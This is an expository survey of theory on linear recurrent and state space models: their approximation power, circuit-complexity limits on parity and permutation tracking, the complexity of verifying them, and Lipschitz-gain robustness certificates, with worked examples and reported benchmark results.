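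### Targets whose memory fades

Stephen Boyd and Leon Chua proved a related theorem in 1985 that covers sequences of every length. It requires the target to have fading memory, meaning that two input sequences with nearly the same recent past produce nearly the same output, however much they differed long ago. If the target also follows the same rule at all times and the inputs are bounded, a finite linear recurrence followed by a polynomial can approximate it at every step.

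An average in which each input loses a tenth of its weight per step has fading memory. If the inputs lie between −1 and 1, all the inputs from 50 or more steps ago can together change the average by only about 0.01. Any smooth function of the average also has fading memory, though the numbers differ. To approximate a target with fading memory, a network can store the most recent inputs in a row of units and compute the output from them with a nonlinear layer. The number of units needed depends on how fast the memory fades and on the permitted error, but not on the length of the sequence.

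Boyd and Chua worked with Volterra series, which are sums of products of past inputs with fixed weights. Multiplying the outputs of K linear recurrences produces products of K inputs. Wang and Xue (2023), in *State-space Models with Layer-wise Nonlinearity are Universal Approximators with Exponential Decaying Memory*, apply this to state space models. According to Orvieto and colleagues, Wang and Xue also prove that five linear recurrences with nonlinear layers between them can approximate any continuous function from a sequence to a single number, if the layers can be as wide as necessary. Wang and Xue point out that stacking linear recurrences does not stop their memory from decaying exponentially.

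*On the Curse of Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Li and E, 2020) studied linear recurrences in continuous time that learn linear targets. It found that long-term memory in the target requires many units and hampers training, and that both effects grow exponentially as the memory gets longer. *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* (2023) summarises the first effect with a formula: an error of ε may require about ε^(−1/ω) units, where ω is smaller the more slowly the target's memory fades. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01 would then take 100 units for ω = 1, 10,000 for ω = 0.5 and 100 million for ω = 0.25. As the survey notes, this is not a proven minimum, so a better choice of weights might need far fewer units.

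Boyd and Chua's theorem does not cover parity, which lacks fading memory because the first bit always matters as much as the last. The theorem of Orvieto and colleagues covers parity only for sequences up to a chosen length, and increasing that length may require a larger network.

### Permutations and the depth of circuits

A trained model has a fixed size but may receive inputs of any length. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) study what such a model can compute by comparing it with circuits of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. Gates that do not depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long a fully parallel computation takes.

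The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of the length. The circuits use AND, OR and NOT gates, plus threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Gates may have any number of inputs. Parity is in TC0. For each odd k, the circuit checks that at least k inputs are 1 but not k + 1, and an OR gate combines the results. A longer string needs more gates, but the depth stays the same.

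Circuits for problems in the class NC1 have gates with at most two inputs, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Composing permutations of a fixed number of objects is in NC1. A circuit can combine 1,024 permutations in neighbouring pairs to get 512, combine those to get 256, and finish after ten rounds. Doubling the length adds one round. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. If so, composing permutations of five objects is one of them, because a TC0 solution to it would yield one for every problem in NC1. Composing permutations of four or fewer objects is in TC0.

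Merrill and colleagues prove that state space models stay within TC0 if their transition matrices are fixed or diagonal. Unrolling the recurrence gives the state as a sum of inputs, each multiplied by a product of transition matrices. This product is a power of A if the transition matrix A is fixed, and a separate product of numbers for each coordinate if the matrices are diagonal and vary with the input. Threshold circuits of fixed depth can compute these powers, products and sums, so they can reproduce one layer of the model, and a fixed number of layers still gives a fixed depth. The argument does not cover dense matrices that change with the input, because a product of many different matrices can encode a composition of permutations.

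If the conjecture is true, no S4 or Mamba model can compose permutations of five objects at every input length. The same holds for any task that contains this one, such as tracking a chessboard from moves given only as a starting and a target square. The proof allows the number of bits per stored number to grow with the logarithm of the input length, a looser limit than real hardware imposes. It does not rule out a model that succeeds up to some length, or one whose number of layers grows with the input length. An earlier claim that linear state space models can simulate any recurrent network relied on an unlimited number of layers.

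In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, S4, Mamba and transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to compose permutations, while an ordinary nonlinear recurrent network did with one layer. The state space models also had trouble with easier state-tracking tasks that the theorem does not rule out, so some of their difficulties must have another source, such as training or limited precision.

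### Parity at every length

Parity is in TC0, so the circuit argument does not rule out a state space model that computes it. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) shows that finite precision prevents some of these models from doing so. The paper lets a number have arbitrarily many digits before the point but only a fixed number p of binary digits after it, regardless of the input length. Under this assumption, no diagonal model with a fixed transition matrix can recognise parity at every input length, at least if every eigenvalue's angle is a rational fraction of a full turn. Neither can any model whose factors depend on the input but are never negative, such as Mamba.

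A fixed linear recurrence can compute parity on strings that contain only ones. With the update h_t = −h_(t-1) + x_t, the state alternates between 1 and 0, which is the parity of the string so far. But the update flips the state's sign at every step, even when the input is 0. On the string 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 the state goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, so its absolute value is the number of ones so far, not their parity.

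Other fixed factors fail in a similar way. If a factor's angle is a rational fraction of a turn, applying it m times, for some m, gives a whole number of turns and so multiplies the state by a positive number. On a string with a 1 at every m-th position, the state after each 1 therefore settles down or keeps growing in a regular way, while the parity changes at each 1.

A growing state still contains the count, but the layers that Sarrof and colleagues analyse cannot use it once it becomes too large, because they normalise the state by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. If the state consists of a count n and a constant 1, the normalised values approach √2 and 0 as n increases. When these values are rounded to ten binary digits after the point, every count above about 2,900 gives the same two numbers, so the later layers cannot determine whether the count is odd or even.

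A fixed recurrence can have negative factors, and Mamba's factors can respond to the input. In *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs*, Khavari, Shakerinava and colleagues (2025) asked whether stacking the two kinds of layer would combine these advantages, and proved that no stack of Mamba layers and layers of S4D, a diagonal version of S4, computes parity at every length. Earlier proofs for non-negative models used strings of ones, but a fixed layer with a negative factor can compute parity on those strings. Khavari and colleagues therefore used repeated blocks of zeros and ones, such as 01 01 01, each containing an odd number of ones. Over one block, Mamba's non-negative factors multiply to another non-negative factor, so at finite precision its state stops changing from block to block while the parity keeps flipping.

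They also trained two-layer models on strings of 8 bits and tested them on strings of up to 10,000.

| Model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear recurrent network | 100% | 100% |
| S4D | 99.7% | 50% |
| Mamba | 100% | 50% |
| Mamba and S4D | 100% | 50% |

There are only 256 strings of 8 bits, so a model can get a perfect training score by memorising them. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent accuracy. The experiment shows that training did not produce a general rule, and the theorem explains why the last three models could not have learned one.

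The theorem covers only diagonal layers, so it does not quite establish the claim in the paper's title, that a single layer must have both input dependence and negative eigenvalues. Khavari and colleagues call the general requirement a hypothesis. Their analysis also leaves out components such as layer normalisation. A diagonal layer with both properties can compute parity, because it can change the sign of its state only when the input is a one.

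*On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) describes what layers with fixed transition matrices and input-dependent diagonal layers can do together at fixed precision. A fixed transition matrix can permute its units in a cycle, which lets a model count steps modulo any number and so recognise strings of even length. Input-dependent diagonal layers cannot recognise these strings at fixed precision. A model with both kinds of layer can recognise every regular language (one that a finite-state machine can recognise) in AC0, which is TC0 without threshold gates. Parity is regular but lies outside AC0, which is consistent with the result of Khavari and colleagues.

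### More layers at length 20

These impossibility results apply to inputs of unlimited length. *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, 2026) tested parity at a fixed length of 20. Each input consisted of five separate streams of 1s and −1s, and at every step the network had to output the product of each stream so far, which is −1 if the number of −1s is odd. The experiment used 10,000 training sequences and compared networks that apply the nonlinear function tanh only between layers with networks that apply it inside the recurrence.

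| Where tanh acts | Layers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only between layers | 1 or 2 | Does not learn the task |
| Only between layers | 4 or 8 | Error approaches zero with more than 50 units per layer |
| Inside the recurrence | 1 | Learns the task with fewer than 20 units |

Depth could help in a simple way. The first layer can multiply each input by the one before it, giving the parity of the last two inputs. The second can multiply two of these results from two steps apart, giving the parity of the last four. Five such layers cover 32 steps, and doubling the length takes one more layer. Each layer only has to store a few earlier values, which a fixed recurrence can do, and combine them nonlinearly. Nobody has shown that the trained networks use this method.

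But two layers of 100 units can represent the task for all five streams at this length. In the first layer, 20 units per stream can each count the −1s and use a steep tanh to compare the count with a different threshold. The second layer can alternately add and subtract their outputs, giving a value that flips each time the count goes up by one. The two-layer networks therefore probably failed because of their size or the difficulty of training them.

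Lizaire and colleagues interpret the experiment as support for a theorem about unlimited length. They prove that a single recurrent layer that multiplies its state by its input can compute some functions that networks with nonlinearities only between layers cannot compute at any fixed depth and width. An experiment at length 20 cannot test this, and universality at bounded length would predict the deeper networks' success. Two assumptions also limit how far the proof applies to parity. It requires invertible activation functions, such as tanh, and it counts the dimensions of real-valued inputs. A string of bits does not need one dimension per bit, as the base-4 example shows.

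### A running sum followed by a cosine

With a different nonlinear layer, a fixed recurrence can compute parity for inputs of every length. One unit keeps a running sum of the bits, s_t = s_(t-1) + x_t, and the nonlinear layer computes cos(πs_t), which is 1 if the sum is even and −1 if it is odd.

| Bit | Sum | cos(π × sum) | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | Odd |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Even |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Even |
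| 1 | 3 | −1 | Odd |

This always works in exact arithmetic. It does not contradict the results of Sarrof and colleagues, because their layers normalise the state and contain no cosine. It also does not contradict the results of Lizaire and colleagues, because a cosine is not invertible.

A cosine works because it oscillates forever. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, which must change direction T − 1 times to alternate between 0 and 1 on the sums 0 to T. A single hidden layer needs at least one unit for each change of direction. Extra layers help because each can fold the range of sums in half, but any fixed ReLU network still covers only a limited range.

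The base-4 unit stores more information than the running sum, but no continuous function can read parity from its state at every length. The string 1 gives a state of 1. A string with a 1 at each end and only zeros between them gives a state slightly above 1, and the difference shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. The first string has odd parity and all the others have even parity, so the output would have to jump at 1. The running sum avoids this problem because each 1 adds a full unit to the state, however long ago it arrived.

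Precision limits the network even if a nonlinear layer computes a cosine. A running sum in 32-bit floats eventually stops growing, and later layers can't recover the lost information. Sarrof and colleagues define finite precision so that the integer part of a number can have any number of digits. Under that definition the sum stays correct, and the limit comes from the nonlinear layer. If the total number of bits is fixed, the sum fails first.

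A cosine would not be enough to compose permutations of five objects. The whole network remains in TC0 with any nonlinear layer that fixed-depth threshold circuits can compute at the precision Merrill and colleagues assume. In exact arithmetic, a recurrence could store the entire list of permutations in its state, but the nonlinear layer would then have to compose them all.

The running sum also cannot correct errors. If each step adds an error of 0.001, the sum is off by 0.5 after 500 steps, so the cosine is zero whether the true count is odd or even. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove a general version of this for updates in which the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. If such a recurrence preserves its representations of the tracked states exactly, it also preserves any error that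 moves one representation towards another. A nonlinear function inside the recurrence can instead correct a slightly wrong state at each step.

Chung and colleagues trained models on parity with strings of up to 60 symbols and recorded the longest strings on which accuracy stayed at 90 per cent or more. One layer of a dense linear recurrence did not learn the task, but two layers reached length 100. A recurrence with tanh inside it reached 1,000, the longest length tested, with one layer or two. Some linear recurrences with input-dependent matrices also reached 1,000, so uncorrected errors can stay small enough over strings of that length.

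## What can still be verified once nonlinear layers are added

Nonlinear layers let a model compute much more than a fixed linear recurrence can, but the formula for the exact output interval no longer holds. Finding exact answers takes a lot of computation, and if inputs can have any length, no algorithm can always find them. Engineers can still build a limit on amplification into the network and derive guarantees from it, though the guarantees are usually loose.

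### A model that checks records

Alsmann and Lange study satisfiability for models that read a string of symbols, pass it through several linear recurrences with a small ReLU network after each, and accept if the final output is 1. Satisfiability is undecidable if the string can have any length and numbers can have any precision, even if every transition matrix is fixed and diagonal.

The proof uses counter machines, which are very simple computers with a finite number of states and two counters that hold whole numbers. In each state, the machine either adds 1 to a counter or checks whether a counter is zero. If the counter is zero, the machine can move to a different state, and otherwise it subtracts 1 from that counter. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it ever reaches its final state.

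The model in the proof does not run the machine. It reads a claimed record of a run, with one symbol for each action and the state that follows it, and checks the record with three layers:

- The first layer keeps the two counters as running sums, adding 1 or −1 according to the claimed action.
- The second layer recovers the previous state with the division-by-four trick. ReLU units then check that the machine's rules allow the step, that no subtraction has made a counter negative, and that a counter is zero whenever the record claims so. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x + 1) − 2 ReLU(x)) equals 1 if x is zero and 0 if x is any other whole number.
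- The third layer adds up the errors. The model accepts if the total is zero and the last state is the final one.

Suppose a machine adds 1 to a counter twice, then subtracts 1 until the counter is zero, and stops. The following record leaves out one subtraction.

| Step | Claimed action | Counter | Errors so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Add 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Subtract 1 | 1 | 0 |
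| 4 | Counter is zero, stop | 1 | 1 |

The model rejects this record but accepts the one with both subtractions. In general, it accepts some input exactly when the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm for satisfiability would also decide whether a counter machine reaches its final state.

The result still holds if the number of bits used to store each value grows only logarithmically with input length, because a counter never exceeds the number of steps. Under the same assumption, Merrill and colleagues proved that these models stay within TC0. A class of models can therefore be impossible to verify in general even if it is too weak to compose permutations of five objects, as it would be if TC0 ≠ NC1, which is widely conjectured. This is possible because the model only has to check a record given as input, which is much easier than producing one, while verification has to cover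 all inputs and therefore every possible record.

The counters and the error total need units with a factor of exactly 1, whose stored values do not decay. The proof therefore does not cover models in which every factor is below 1.

### Strings of limited length

If the string can have at most n symbols, there are finitely many strings to try, and satisfiability becomes NP-complete, like the verification of ReLU networks. We can quickly check a proposed string by running the model on it once, but no known method always finds a satisfying string quickly.

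Alsmann and Lange show that finding a solution is hard by starting from 0-1 integer programming, the problem of deciding whether some of the columns in a table of numbers add up to a given target. Suppose the columns are (3, 1, 0), (5, 0, 2) and (2, 4, 1), and the target is (5, 5, 1). The model has one input symbol per column. Three units add up the chosen columns, and three more count how often each symbol occurs. After the string "1, 3", the sums are (5, 5, 1) and the counts are (1, 0, 1). The ReLU network accepts because the sums match the target and no count exceeds 1. Without the counts, a model for the target (6, 2, 0) would accept "1, 1", which uses the first column twice.

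The recurrence here only keeps running sums, so the difficulty comes from the ReLU network. Without that network, the symbols contribute to the score independently, so choosing the best symbol at each position gives the highest score for a given length. For 100 positions and 26 symbols, this means comparing 2,600 contributions rather than scoring all 26^100 strings.

The transition matrix in this proof is the identity, which is both fixed and diagonal. The problem is therefore NP-complete for models with fixed matrices and for models with input-dependent diagonal ones. This assumes that n, the limit on string length, is written in unary, as n strokes, which makes the problem's description grow with n. In binary, a limit of a million takes only 20 digits, so the allowed strings can be too long to write down in time polynomial in the length of the description.

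### Numbers of limited precision

Limiting the precision also makes satisfiability decidable. If a model has L recurrences with d units each and stores b bits per unit, its combined state takes Ldb bits and has at most 2^(Ldb) possible values. While reading a string of more than 2^(Ldb) symbols, the model must therefore be in the same combined state twice before the last symbol. Deleting the symbols between those two points does not affect the rest of the run, so the model gives the same answer for the shorter string. If the model accepts at least one string, it therefore accepts one with at most 2^(Ldb) symbols. Alsmann and Lange state a larger bound, 2^(2Ldb), which is also enough to prove decidability.

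Such bounds are far too large for a search in practice. With four recurrences of 64 units each and 16 bits per unit, 2^(Ldb) has 1,234 digits. But the search needs little memory, because an algorithm can guess the string one symbol at a time and keep only the current states and a step count. The problem is therefore in PSPACE, the class of problems that can be solved with polynomial memory. Most researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems, the hardest in this class, to be harder than NP-complete ones.

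For models with input-dependent diagonal matrices, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete with as few as six bits per number. They translate formulas of temporal logic, which describe sequences with operators such as "next" and "until", into models with one or two layers for each part of the formula. The formula "p until q" holds at a position if q holds there, or if p holds there and the whole formula holds at the next position. The model reads the sequence backwards, so it has already evaluated the next position and can use the update

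h_t = p_t h_(t-1) + q_t

where p_t and q_t are 1 if p and q hold and 0 otherwise. The factor p_t keeps the old value while p holds and erases it when p fails, which this unit could not do with a fixed factor.

As written, the unit keeps counting up if p and q both hold for many steps. Six bits are then enough only if the arithmetic stops at the largest number instead of wrapping round to the smallest. Replacing the factor p_t with p_t(1 − q_t) keeps the state at 0 or 1, so it cannot overflow.

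| Restriction | Fixed matrices | Input-dependent diagonal matrices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| Maximum length, in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Constant number of bits | In PSPACE | PSPACE-complete from six bits |
| Number of bits given in unary | NP-hard, in PSPACE | PSPACE-complete |

For fixed matrices, Alsmann and Lange prove only that the problem is NP-hard when the number of bits is part of the input. Their integer-programming proof does not apply to a constant number of bits, because larger tables produce larger sums, which need more bits.

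### Are fixed matrices easier to verify?

The last two rows of the table differ in what researchers have proved so far about the two kinds of model, so they don't show that models with fixed matrices are easier to verify. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* conjectures that models with fixed matrices cannot evaluate "since", which is "until" with time reversed. The paper notes that this is hard to prove because the units of a fixed recurrence can interact in complicated ways. Even if the conjecture is true, another construction could show that verifying these models is PSPACE-hard.

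The problem seems to be PSPACE-complete for fixed matrices too, at least on hardware where arithmetic stops at the largest number. The argument uses a network that checks the record of a computation. Suppose the computation uses n memory cells, and the input lists the contents of all n cells after each step. A fixed matrix can pass the last n + 2 symbols along a row of units, and ReLU units can compare each new symbol with the three symbols, about n positions earlier, that determine it. One more unit adds up the errors. Because the arithmetic stops at the largest number, a positive error total never returns to zero, so a constant number of bits is enough. If the arithmetic wraps round instead, many errors could add up to zero, and this argument fails.

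State space models do not look easier to verify than transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Alsmann and Lange point out that earlier work found similar complexity results for transformer encoders.

### Gain

Engineers often settle for a certificate that is sound but not exact, so it may fail to cover some safe inputs. The simplest certificates put an upper bound on how much a network can amplify a change to its input.

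*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) measures the size of a sequence as the square root of the sum of its squared entries over all steps. A system has gain at most γ if the size of its output is never more than γ times the size of its input. For a linear recurrence that starts at zero, the size of a change in the output is then also at most γ times the size of the change in the input, because the change in the output is the system's response to the change in the input. For a nonlinear network, this limit on changes is a separate requirement. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) calls this stronger property incremental gain, and it is also known as a Lipschitz bound.

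If a classifier has incremental gain at most γ and its score is m above the threshold, no change to the input of total size below m/γ can alter the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that this certificate takes only one forward pass (a single run of the network).

For a linear recurrence, the bounded real lemma gives the gain exactly. Suppose the output at each step is Ch + Du, where h is the state before the update. The gain is below γ if there is a positive definite matrix P such that, with V(h) = hᵀPh,

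V(Ah + Bu) − V(h) + ‖Ch + Du‖² < γ²‖u‖²

for every state h and input u that are not both zero. V acts as a store of energy. In each step, the output and any increase in the store together have to stay below γ² times the energy of the input. When we add up all the steps, the stored amounts cancel except for the first, which is zero, and the last, which is never negative. The total output energy is therefore at most γ² times the total input energy. The lemma also states the converse: if a recurrence with spectral radius below 1 has gain below γ, a suitable P exists. Finding P is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently.

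For a single unit with the update ah + bu, output ch and |a| < 1, the gain is

|cb| / (1 − |a|)

and the best choice for P is the number c²/(1 − |a|). For example, the running average with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and c = 1 has gain 1, and P is 10. The left-hand side of the inequality is then

10(0.9h + 0.1u)² − 10h² + h² = u² − 0.9(h − u)²

which is below γ²u² for every γ above 1. The worst case is h = u, when a constant input has brought the average to the same value.

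With a fixed gain, longer memory requires smaller weights. At γ = 1, |cb| can be up to 0.1 for a unit with a = 0.9, but only up to 0.01 for a unit with a = 0.99. A running sum has a = 1, so it has no finite gain.

The same problem affects every model that outputs the parity of the string so far. Changing the first bit flips every output. If the outputs are 1 and −1, the output sequence for a T-step string changes by 2√T in Euclidean norm, while the input changes by 1. A model with finite incremental gain therefore cannot compute running parity at every length, however powerful its nonlinear layers are.

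### How loose is a gain bound?

Even for a linear recurrence, a gain bound can be much looser than the exact interval. The two-unit recurrence in the earlier example has a gain of 3/√2, or about 2.12. If each input can change by up to d, the Euclidean norm of the change over T steps is at most d√T, so the gain bound on the change in the score is about 2.12d√T.

| Steps | Exact half-width | Box propagation | Gain |
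|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25d | 3.75d | 3.67d |
| 100 | 4.00d | 6.00d | 21.2d |

At three steps the gain bound is slightly tighter than box propagation, but it keeps growing with the length of the sequence. It is better suited to attacks with a limited total size, because if the whole change has size d, the bound is 2.12d whatever the sequence length.

The incremental gain of a network with several layers is at most the product of the gains of its recurrences, provided that the nonlinear layers are 1-Lipschitz, meaning they never increase the distance between two inputs. ReLU applied to each coordinate is 1-Lipschitz. If three recurrences have gains of 2, 0.5 and 3, for example, the network has incremental gain at most 3.

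The product of the layers' gains can be far larger than the network's actual gain because different layers amplify different inputs. For example, if a running average with factor 0.9 is followed by a unit with factor −0.9, and both have an input weight of 0.1, each has gain 1 and so the product is 1. But the average passes on constant inputs and almost cancels alternating ones, while the other unit does the opposite. If a ReLU between them stays active, the pair multiplies the size of any input change by at most 0.01/0.19, or about 0.053, so the product is 19 times too large.

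*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) argues that this looseness also harms training. Making a network satisfy a loose bound restricts its layers more than necessary, which reduces its accuracy at a given level of robustness. The paper's design passes information from one state space layer to the next to tighten the overall bound.

Another option is to analyse all the layers together. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) uses a semidefinite program to compute a certified Lipschitz bound for a recurrent network. On a simulated system of water tanks, the bound was reasonably tight even for longer sequences, and including known input limits improved it only modestly. The drawback is that such programs typically grow with the total number of neurons, as Wang and colleagues note. They propose a smaller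 program for feedback systems, with control conditions that depend on the widths of the network's last two layers but not on its depth.

### Building the bound into the weights

A designer can also guarantee a bound on the total gain during training. In L2RU, a state space model with fixed transition matrices, the user chooses this bound in advance. Training adjusts unrestricted numbers, and formulas turn them into weights that always satisfy the bound, so ordinary gradient descent works without added constraints or penalties.

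Each L2RU layer adds its result to its input. If its recurrence has gain γ_i and its nonlinear part has Lipschitz bound ζ_i, the layer can amplify a change in its input by at most 1 + γ_i ζ_i. The product of these limits bounds the amplification across all layers, and the final linear map is scaled to compensate. For example, with three layers and γ_i = ζ_i = 1, the product is 8. If the total gain must not exceed 1 and the first linear map has norm 1, the final map must have norm 1/8.

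Massai and colleagues give two constructions for the recurrences. The first produces dense transition matrices and can represent almost every recurrence that meets the bound, as long as its state, input and output have the same dimension. The second uses diagonal matrices. It computes factors with absolute values below 1, derives P from them and shrinks B and C until the inequality of the bounded real lemma holds. This P may not be the best choice, so the construction rules out some recurrences that would also meet the bound. The advantage of a diagonal recurrence is that a computer can process many time steps in parallel.

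In a test without nonlinear layers, both constructions were trained to imitate an eight-unit linear system with a gain of 3, under gain bounds from 1 to 12. The learned gains always stayed within the bound. The dense version reached a gain of 3 once the bound was somewhat higher than that. The diagonal version's gain stayed well below 3 even under looser bounds, and its errors were much larger throughout.

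Massai and colleagues then compared complete three-layer models on Cascaded Tanks, a benchmark for predicting the fluid level in two connected tanks that can overflow.

| | Dense matrices | Diagonal matrices |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 1,358 | 1,385 |
| Test error (root mean square) | 0.316 ± 0.054 | 0.430 ± 0.140 |
| Training time | 83.2 s | 12.9 s |
| Learned gain bound | 1.30 | 1.90 |

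Massai and colleagues estimate that these errors would have ranked about 6th and 16th among the benchmark's entries at the time. The experiment does not measure how much a prescribed bound increases error, because training could change the bound and the comparison includes no uncertified model with the same layers. The results also come from only four runs per version.

The models in this test use gated linear units, which multiply one weighted sum by a sigmoid (a smooth function with values between 0 and 1) of another. An ordinary gated unit has no finite Lipschitz bound, because a small change in the second sum can change the product by any amount if the first sum is large enough. The output is never larger in magnitude than the first sum, so its size can still be bounded, but certifying how much it can change when the input changes requires a modified unit.

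### Nonlinear recurrences with a guarantee

Similar constructions exist for networks that apply nonlinear functions inside the recurrence. In a recurrent equilibrium network (REN), a linear recurrence and a layer of activation functions form a feedback loop. The activations w at each step can also depend on one another, as in w = σ(Dw + v), where σ is the activation function and v comes from the state and the input. The network must then solve this equation at every step, which is slow. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes the term Dw and replaces the layer of activation functions with an ordinary deep network that is 1-Lipschitz.

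For stability, R2DN requires the linear part of the loop to have gain below 1. A single unit with the update ax + bφ(cx), where φ is 1-Lipschitz, shows why. Its linear part has gain |cb|/(1 − |a|), which is below 1 exactly when |a| + |cb| is below 1. With a = 0.5 and cb = 0.4, the gain is 0.8, and the difference between two states that receive the same inputs shrinks to at most |a| + |cb| = 0.9 of its size at every step. Barbara and colleagues call a network contracting if such differences decay exponentially.

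To guarantee this property throughout training, Barbara and colleagues build the weights from a matrix of the form XᵀX, which has no negative eigenvalues for any X, plus other terms that are never negative. A second version also enforces a chosen Lipschitz bound. It leaves out the direct linear path from the current input to the output, and they acknowledge that this omission may limit what the model can represent under a tight bound.

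The experiments compare contracting RENs and R2DNs of similar size on predicting the vibrations of an F-16 aircraft, estimating the state of a simulated chemical system, controlling a linear system and classifying images one pixel at a time. The R2DNs performed about as well as the RENs on most tasks, though they were slightly worse at predicting vibrations and classifying colour images, and better at estimating the chemical system's state. They also ran much faster.

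| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft vibrations, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22 times |
| Chemical system, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30 times |
| Handwritten digits, per image | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27 times |
| Small colour photographs, per image | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 15 times |

These models were contracting, but none had a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The experiments therefore show that R2DN lets models with guaranteed stability run with much less computation, but not how much accuracy would be lost in obtaining a useful robustness certificate.

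### Unrolling to a fixed length

For sequences of a fixed length, one can also convert the model into an ordinary feedforward network and check it with a ReLU verifier. Fixed linear recurrences suit this method because all the states over T steps are weighted sums of the recurrence's inputs, so the whole recurrence becomes one wide linear layer. A model with two nonlinear layers therefore still has two after unrolling, whatever T is, whereas a ReLU inside the recurrence would produce T nonlinear layers in a row.

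*Visualizing Linear RNNs Through Unrolling* uses this conversion to draw the decision boundaries of networks trained on biological signals and handwritten digits. A verifier could analyse the same unrolled networks if all their nonlinear functions are ReLUs. Models such as Mamba are harder to verify than models with fixed matrices because they multiply the state by an input-dependent factor. That product is not piecewise linear, so a ReLU verifier would have to approximate it.

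The number of ReLU units is still a problem. A model with 64 ReLUs per position has 50,176 after reading an image of 784 pixels, while the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified had 300 each. A verifier can avoid most of the case-by-case checking by using linear bounds for units that could be either active or inactive. For example, if a ReLU's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output is at most 0.75(x + 1). *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) carries such bounds backwards through the time steps of a recurrent network until the bound on the score is a weighted sum of the inputs. The half-width formula for linear recurrences then applies to this sum. The result is exact if no ReLU can switch between active and inactive.

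Each unrolled network covers only one sequence length, but if the influence of old inputs fades, a single network can cover all sufficiently long sequences. For the running average with factor 0.9 and inputs between −1 and 1, a verifier can unroll the last 50 steps and let the state before them take any value between −1 and 1. That earlier state hardly affects the final average, and a proof that covers all its possible values holds for every sequence of 50 or more steps.

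## Networks that switch their linear map with each input

Besides adding nonlinear layers, a network can overcome the limits of a fixed linear recurrence by switching its linear map with each input. In the input-switched affine network, the new state is still a linear function of the old one plus a constant, but each symbol selects its own transition matrix and can therefore change the effect of everything that came before it. Foerster and colleagues designed the network so that people could trace its predictions back to individual characters. The tracing is exact, but a character's traced contribution does not always equal the effect of removing that character.

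### The update

When the network receives the symbol x, it computes

h_t = W_x h_(t-1) + b_x

where W_x is that symbol's transition matrix and b_x is its bias. The raw scores are W_ro h_t + b_ro, where "ro" stands for readout. There is one score for each possible next symbol, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without the softmax, the network is a form of weighted automaton.

The main model predicts the next character in Text8, a collection of Wikipedia text reduced to 26 letters and the space. It has 216 hidden units. Each of the 27 characters has a 216 by 216 matrix and a bias of 216 numbers, which makes 1,265,544 weights. The readout and a learned starting state bring the total to 1,271,619.

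A single unit can show what switching adds. Suppose the state starts at 1, the words "not" and "bad" multiply it by −1, and "very" and "good" leave it unchanged. Then "very good" and "not bad" score 1, while "very bad" and "not good" score −1. No linear recurrence with a fixed matrix can separate these four phrases this way.

Foerster and colleagues name two closely related models. A multiplicative recurrent network from 2011 also switches matrices with each character, but it applies tanh to the state. Herbert Jaeger's observable operator model (2000) is linear, but it has to produce correctly normalised probabilities without a softmax, which restricts its weights and how it can be trained. Foerster and colleagues' network avoids this restriction by using a softmax, so it can be trained with ordinary gradient descent.

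### Scores on text

The usual measure for this task is bits per character, which is the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the network gave each character in advance. Guessing evenly among 27 characters gives a score of 4.75 bits. A score of 1.58 bits is equivalent to guessing evenly among three characters.

Foerster and colleagues compared their network with figures from an earlier study that used the same tuning procedure. The LSTM and the GRU are nonlinear recurrent networks whose gates control what the state keeps.

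| Network | 80,000 parameters | 320,000 parameters | 1.28 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-switched affine network | 1.92 | 1.71 | 1.58 |
| LSTM | 1.85 | 1.68 | 1.59 |
| GRU | 1.83 | 1.66 | 1.59 |
| Plain nonlinear recurrent network | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.59 |

The networks perform practically equally at the largest size, but the input-switched network is the worst at the smallest, probably because it has to divide its parameters among 27 matrices. With 80,000 parameters it can have only about 53 units, while a plain recurrent network can have about 250.

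Two further baselines separate the effect of switching from that of nonlinearity. A fully linear network with one fixed transition matrix reached only 3.1 bits, whatever its size, little better than the 3.3 bits of Naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that treats earlier characters as independent evidence. The results are similar because a softmax turns a sum of scores into a product of factors, and in a fully linear network each earlier character supplies one factor that does not depend on the others.

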